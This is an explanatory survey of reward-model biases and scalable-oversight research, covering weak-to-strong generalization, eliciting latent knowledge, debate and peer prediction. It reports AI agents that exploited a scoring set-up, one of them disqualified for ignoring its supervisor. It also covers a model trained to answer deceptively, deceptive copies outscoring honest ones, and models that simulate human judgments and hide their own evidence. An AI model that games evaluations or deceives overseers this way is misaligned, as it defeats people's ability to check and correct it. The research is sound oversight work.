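Some recent reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared an incorrect solution to a school maths problem with a correct one, in both a short and a long version. An older reward model favoured long solutions, but several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove that preference, were more likely to reject a correct solution if it was long. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty during reinforcement learning, the answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended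 factual questions.

Reward models have a large bias toward confident wording. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, five reward models' accuracy at choosing them over incorrect ones fell by an average of 22.6%. Given the same wrong answer with and without the hedge, every model scored the version without it higher.

The evidence that human raters share this bias is less direct. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which reward models gave hedged statements negative rewards, and takes this as a sign that the human data is biased against uncertainty. *compar:IA* (2026), a report on the French government's platform for comparing chatbots, warns that its users may favour longer and more confident answers, but doesn't measure the effect. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged one 60% of the time, soft labels will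 preserve that preference, as they preserve a preference for agreement.

A developer can find this bias without knowing what raters think, by comparing rewards for the same answer with and without a hedge. Fein and colleagues used such pairs to find a direction in reward models' internal activity that separates hedged from direct answers, and removed it. Afterwards, the models tended to prefer direct answers on questions where they had ranked the correct answer higher, and hedged answers where they had not. The same technique reduced length bias, but sycophancy was much harder to remove.

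## Supervising AI systems on questions experts cannot settle

An AI system may have evidence that every expert has missed on a factual question. If developers train it to match experts' probabilities, it scores best by predicting what the experts would say, even when its own evidence supports a better answer. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Some of these methods provide a better training target than an expert's first answer, but none is guaranteed to correct errors that everyone involved shares.

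### Predicting the expert or reporting the truth

Suppose a model trained on millions of scans has learned a pattern that radiologists don't know about, and uses it to correctly estimate one patient's chance of cancer at 95%. A radiologist who looks at the same scan says 70%. Training the model on her label would move it away from the correct estimate. Scored against the outcome, 95% would have an expected log loss of 0.199, compared with 0.399 for 70%.

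The radiologist's label fails the earlier condition for a sound target because she has not used everything the model sees. A developer might train only on scans that radiologists judge well and hope that the model learns to give its best estimate on every scan. In a 2021 report on the problem they called *eliciting latent knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained why this can fail. The model could learn to report what its evidence implies about the patient, but it could also become a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude.

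| Scan | Radiologist's probability | Model that reports its best estimate | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training scan 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Training scan 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| New scan with the unknown pattern | 70% | 95% | 70% |

Both models have an average loss of 0.413 on the training scans, so a developer can't use the labels to choose between them. Neither more scans of the same kind nor a test set labelled by radiologists would help. If a few scans that radiologists misjudged get into the training data, the human simulator has the lower loss. Outcomes for those scans would show which model is which, but they are the outcomes a developer is least likely to have.

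### Experiments with weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by putting a small language model in the place of the human expert. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to make a weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new cases, making some mistakes, and they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
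3. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the supervisor and the large model's best performance the student had closed:

share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (best performance − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the large model at its best 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

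The students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, although their only training target was the supervisors' answers. Across 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Recovery on chess puzzles ranged from almost nothing to over 40%, depending on the supervisor. On the preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%.

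The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. They often agreed with a supervisor on more cases than it got right. If a supervisor is 70% accurate and its student agrees with it on 80% of cases, both must be wrong on at least 10% of cases. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on the language questions, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

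Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues discouraged copying by adding a term to the loss that rewards a student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. These gains are in accuracy, and rewarding confidence could make a student's probabilities worse on questions where 70% is the right answer.

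They also give two reasons why the experiment may overstate how well human supervision would work. A language model learns a lot about people from its training text, so human errors may be easier for it to imitate than a small model's errors. That text also contains many human-level answers to questions like those in the tests, so the knowledge tested may be easier to elicit than knowledge no person has written down.

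### Which errors a student corrects

A theorem by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explains how a student can do better than its labels. Define the *misfit* as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels once training is complete. Then

student's squared error ≤ supervisor's squared error − misfit.

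The student's error is therefore lower than the supervisor's by at least the student's misfit to the labels. Suppose a clinic's physicians give probabilities that are 20 points too high on Mondays and correct on Fridays, and that they see equally many similar patients on both days. Their average squared error is 0.02. A model trained without the day as an input learns probabilities that are 10 points too high throughout, so its squared error is 0.01. The reduction of 0.01 equals the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the physicians'. If the day is included as an input, the model fits the labels perfectly and has the same error as the physicians, 0.02.

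A developer can measure the misfit without outcomes, but it shows only the improvement, not the remaining error. In the example, the misfit would still be 0.01 if the physicians were 50 points too high on Mondays and 30 points too high on Fridays.

The proof assumes that the student can represent the true answer and finds the best fit to the labels. It also assumes that the student can learn any weighted average of two functions it can learn. This holds when training adjusts only a network's last linear layer, but usually not when it adjusts the whole network. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version with extra error terms for finite data and for students that can only approximate the true answer.

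The theorem also uses squared error, while most classifiers train on cross-entropy. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends it to classification, but only with the student and the label swapped in the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the earlier example with labels of 50% and 90%, a model trained on that swapped loss learns 75% instead of the ordinary average of 70%. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) explains that the same method of proof doesn't extend directly to the usual order. Students may still improve under ordinary cross-entropy, as they did in OpenAI's experiments, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

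*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes which labelling errors a student model is likely to correct. The main condition is that cases with wrong labels have many similar cases with correct labels. If the student also treats similar cases alike, it can't reproduce a mistake without also getting some of the similar, correctly labelled cases wrong.

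Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a very crude supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counts words could copy this rule exactly. They instead trained a simple classifier on a pretrained model's numerical representation of each review, which places reviews with similar meanings close together. The table shows results for the worst student from five training runs.

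| Reviews with a label | Supervisor's error rate | Student's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. By Lang and colleagues' measure, the mislabelled negative reviews had much stronger connections to correctly labelled ones. The student also did better than guessing on reviews the supervisor had not labelled, with error rates of 16% and 29%.

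Many human biases fail this condition. If physicians overestimate the risk of pneumonia for every patient, a mislabelled patient has no correctly labelled neighbours. Such a bias is also very easy for a student model to learn. A logistic model, for example, can double every patient's odds by changing only its intercept. A student is therefore more likely to correct a physician's occasional errors than an error that physicians make consistently.

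### What later work has changed

Even with unlimited labels, a student may not improve on its supervisor if its cases differ from those the supervisor learned from. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse data with a minority group, such as photographs of cows away from their usual pastures. In their regression model, a student with enough labels always improves on its supervisor if the minority's share is the same in both sets of data. If the shares differ, it may not, and the improvement tends to shrink with the square of the difference. A change from 10% to 50% therefore tends to reduce the improvement 16 times as much as a change from 10% to 20%. The researchers improved the results on several image datasets by retraining the student on the cases where it was most confident.

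The theory also complicates the choice of experts. Li and Cai prove that weighting supervisors by their accuracy can be far from the best choice for the student model. Suppose one physician's estimates are always 5 points too high, while another's are 20 points too high on half of days and 20 points too low on the rest. Weighting them by the inverse of their squared errors gives the first physician 16 times as much weight, and a model that doesn't see the day learns probabilities 4.7 points too high. Training on the second physician alone would leave no error, because the model can't learn the daily pattern and her errors cancel out. The size and direction of an expert's errors on similar cases would reveal this, but her Brier score on seed questions would not.

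*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that relies on the model's existing knowledge instead of human labels. On a task where language models far outperform people, five annotators were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. The method reached 80%, as high as training on the correct answers. It failed when the desired concept was not one the model would naturally use. For example, the model had no way to guess that the better poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun.

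Such a method can also lead a model to learn something other than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests label-free methods and methods that train on easy questions and then apply the model to hard ones. Prominent features unrelated to truth misled all the methods, and combining several models only partly solved the problem. The methods were also often overconfident on questions of values, which may have no correct answer. What a typical expert would say could be another prominent feature. If so, removing the expert's labels would not prevent a model from becoming a human simulator.

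The largest recent improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways to train a model with 4 billion parameters on labels from a model with half a billion. On a dataset of chat preferences, two researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. One of their methods, which recovered 78%, somewhat resembles the Dawid–Skene model. It estimates the kinds of case in which the smaller model tends to be wrong, then combines that model's label with the larger model's own initial judgment.

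These results show that students can recover much of the gap on preference data, but they may not carry over to other models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, while their second-best method lowered coding performance. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise.

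The agents also had help that is unavailable when nobody knows the outcomes. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score calculated from the correct answers each time. The student never trained on those answers, but the agents used the scores to choose a training method. Some agents exploited the set-up more directly. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor, so the researchers disqualified its entry.

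### More time, and arguments from both sides

Developers can also improve the judgments they train on, for example by giving experts more time. A physician might say 80% after one minute with a patient's file and 45% after an hour checking how common the disease is. In 2018, Owain Evans and colleagues proposed collecting many quick judgments and a few slow ones, and training a model to predict the slow judgment for every case. At these speeds, 10,000 quick judgments and 200 slow ones would take about 367 hours, compared with 10,000 hours if all 10,000 were slow. The slow judgments show how far the quick ones are off on average, just as known outcomes do for a model's predictions in prediction-powered inference.

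Evans and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgments on rough numerical estimates and the truth of political statements, but concluded that their dataset had serious limitations. The idea therefore still lacks a good test. Predicting slow judgments also can't correct errors that remain after reflection. If the true chance of disease is 33%, a model that perfectly predicts the physician's slow judgment will still give an estimate 12 points too high. Even with unlimited time to think, a specialist could not determine how often comatose patients would have recovered if doctors had continued life support.

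In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides which is right. The judge's probability after the debate can serve as a soft label. Ideally, each system exposes false claims by the other that the judge would have missed. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were 88% accurate after a debate between language models, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

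This shows that debate can help people choose the right answer, but judges who are usually right can still be overconfident, which would make their probabilities poor soft labels. A developer can check their calibration on questions with known answers, but the result may not hold for harder questions. The debaters in the experiment could also quote the story as evidence, but no such text exists for a question about 2040.

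A judge's biases can also affect the result. If judges trust confident wording, both debaters can use it, so the effect may partly cancel out. But a false belief about the subject helps only one side. For example, a judge who is sure that most patients with a cough and fever have pneumonia will be easier to persuade of that diagnosis, and the opposing debater has to overcome her belief before arguing about the patient.

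### Assumptions that people would endorse

In 2020, Christiano proposed *learning the prior*, which asks people to judge general assumptions instead of individual cases. An AI system searches for a written set of assumptions, Z, that makes this total as high as possible:

ln(probability people give Z before seeing the data) + sum of ln(probability that people who accept Z would give each known outcome)

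A set of assumptions, Z, scores higher if people find it plausible and if it explains the known cases. People, or models trained to imitate them, then use the best Z to answer questions without known outcomes.

Suppose doctors tend to photograph worrying moles with a ruler beside them. Under one set of assumptions, a ruler means cancer, and under another, irregular edges do. Both fit the known cases equally well, so a network trained on the photographs could learn either. If people find the second explanation 1,000 times as plausible, its total is 6.9 higher (the natural log of 1,000). The search would choose the ruler only if it predicted the known outcomes well enough to make up that difference.

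Christiano's proposal was theoretical and included no experiment. A useful set of assumptions might be far too long for one person to read, so people would need help from AI systems to judge it, which raises the original problem again. The method would also preserve errors in people's judgments of what is plausible. For example, many physicians once dismissed the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A search guided by their prior could have rejected that correct explanation if few outcomes were known.

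### Specialists who rule out answers

A cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease may still be able to say that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments to test AI systems on questions that no single expert can answer. Each possible answer must belong to a different field. For every question, a randomly chosen specialist says only whether the answer lies in her field. A yes identifies the correct answer, and a no rules out one option.

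Suppose there are K options, and q is the share of ruled-out options that the AI system avoided choosing. Its accuracy is then, on average,

(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and q = 92%, the estimated accuracy is 76%. The formula works because a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option the specialist ruled out, so an AI system that is wrong on 24% of questions will choose a ruled-out option 8% of the time.

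Ruling out an option gives less information than naming the right one. Matching the precision of one correct answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/A judgments that each rule out one option, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. That is about 3.6 judgments with four options and 76% accuracy. It is 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy, which is roughly the situation in one of the paper's tests on Japanese company reports.

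In a test on medical exam questions, accuracy estimates from 300 ruled-out options averaged 92.67%, almost matching the 92.66% calculated from all the correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broader benchmark, the average was about one point off, but individual estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents, and the resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

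However, no specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the labels from the answer keys, so the simulated specialists never made a mistake. Real specialists could fail to recognise unusual cases in their own field. Suppose each question has four options and this happens on 10% of questions. Every specialist says no on those questions, so each option is equally likely to be ruled out, including the correct one. An AI system that answers everything correctly would then appear to be about 90% accurate, and so would one that gets exactly those unusual cases wrong. The labels therefore can't be used to distinguish a system that knows more than the specialists from one that misses the same cases they do.

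Asking all four specialists about some of the questions would help, because if they all say no to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. Asking for probabilities would reveal more. If the specialists separately give their own fields 40%, 30%, 50% and 20%, the total is 140%, so at least one of the probabilities is too high. A developer can detect this without knowing the outcome, but can't tell from the total who is wrong. The developer also can't detect errors that cancel out, as when one specialist's overestimate offsets another's underestimate.

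### Peer prediction between models

The payment schemes that reward people when their judgments help predict other people's judgments can also work between AI systems. Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate the idea in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* with a puzzle about a circle of radius 1 that rolls once around a circle of radius 3. Most people think the small circle turns three times, but it turns four times. Someone who knows this can predict that others will say three, whereas someone who believes the answer is three is unlikely to predict that others will say four. Someone who can't solve the puzzle can therefore still learn who knows more by comparing how well people predict each other's answers.

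In their method, a third model, called the expert, reads one system's answer and predicts another's. The first system's score is

ln(probability of the second answer after reading the first) − ln(probability of the second answer before reading it).

If the first answer raises the expert's probability for the second from 20% to 50%, the first answer scores 0.92. The method then averages these scores over different pairs of systems. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) proves that honesty is an equilibrium, and the highest-scoring one, if all the systems and experts start from the same prior. If their priors differ, the result can still hold approximately when the group is large and varied.

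They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Retraining it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet this method worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. They argue that an expert too weak to solve a problem has to rely on the answers it reads, so misleading answers do more damage to its predictions and earn lower scores.

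The scores were less useful for identifying correct answers. The table shows their correlation with correctness, alongside the results of asking the same model to judge the answer directly.

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

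Peer prediction worked better than direct judgment with the small models but worse with the large ones. A developer without correct answers would not know which method to use. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert using a small set of questions with known answers.

The results also varied by subject. When they averaged scores and accuracy within subjects, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. They suspect that systems' priors differ more outside the sciences. Such differences would weaken the method on many of the questions where developers most need expert judgment.

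Peer prediction can also reward an error that most systems share. In a test with four copies of one model and an expert model with 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two copies were deceptive. This happened less with a much smaller expert model, though results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive.

Systems that learned the same mistake from human text could have the same effect without intending to deceive. Suppose nearly all of them answer "three" to the circle puzzle, and the expert starts with a 50% probability that any other system will give that answer. If reading "three" raises that probability to 90%, the answer earns 0.59 for each system that agrees. If reading "four" lowers it to 20%, the correct answer loses 0.92 for each system that says "three". Training on these scores would teach the systems to repeat the mistake.
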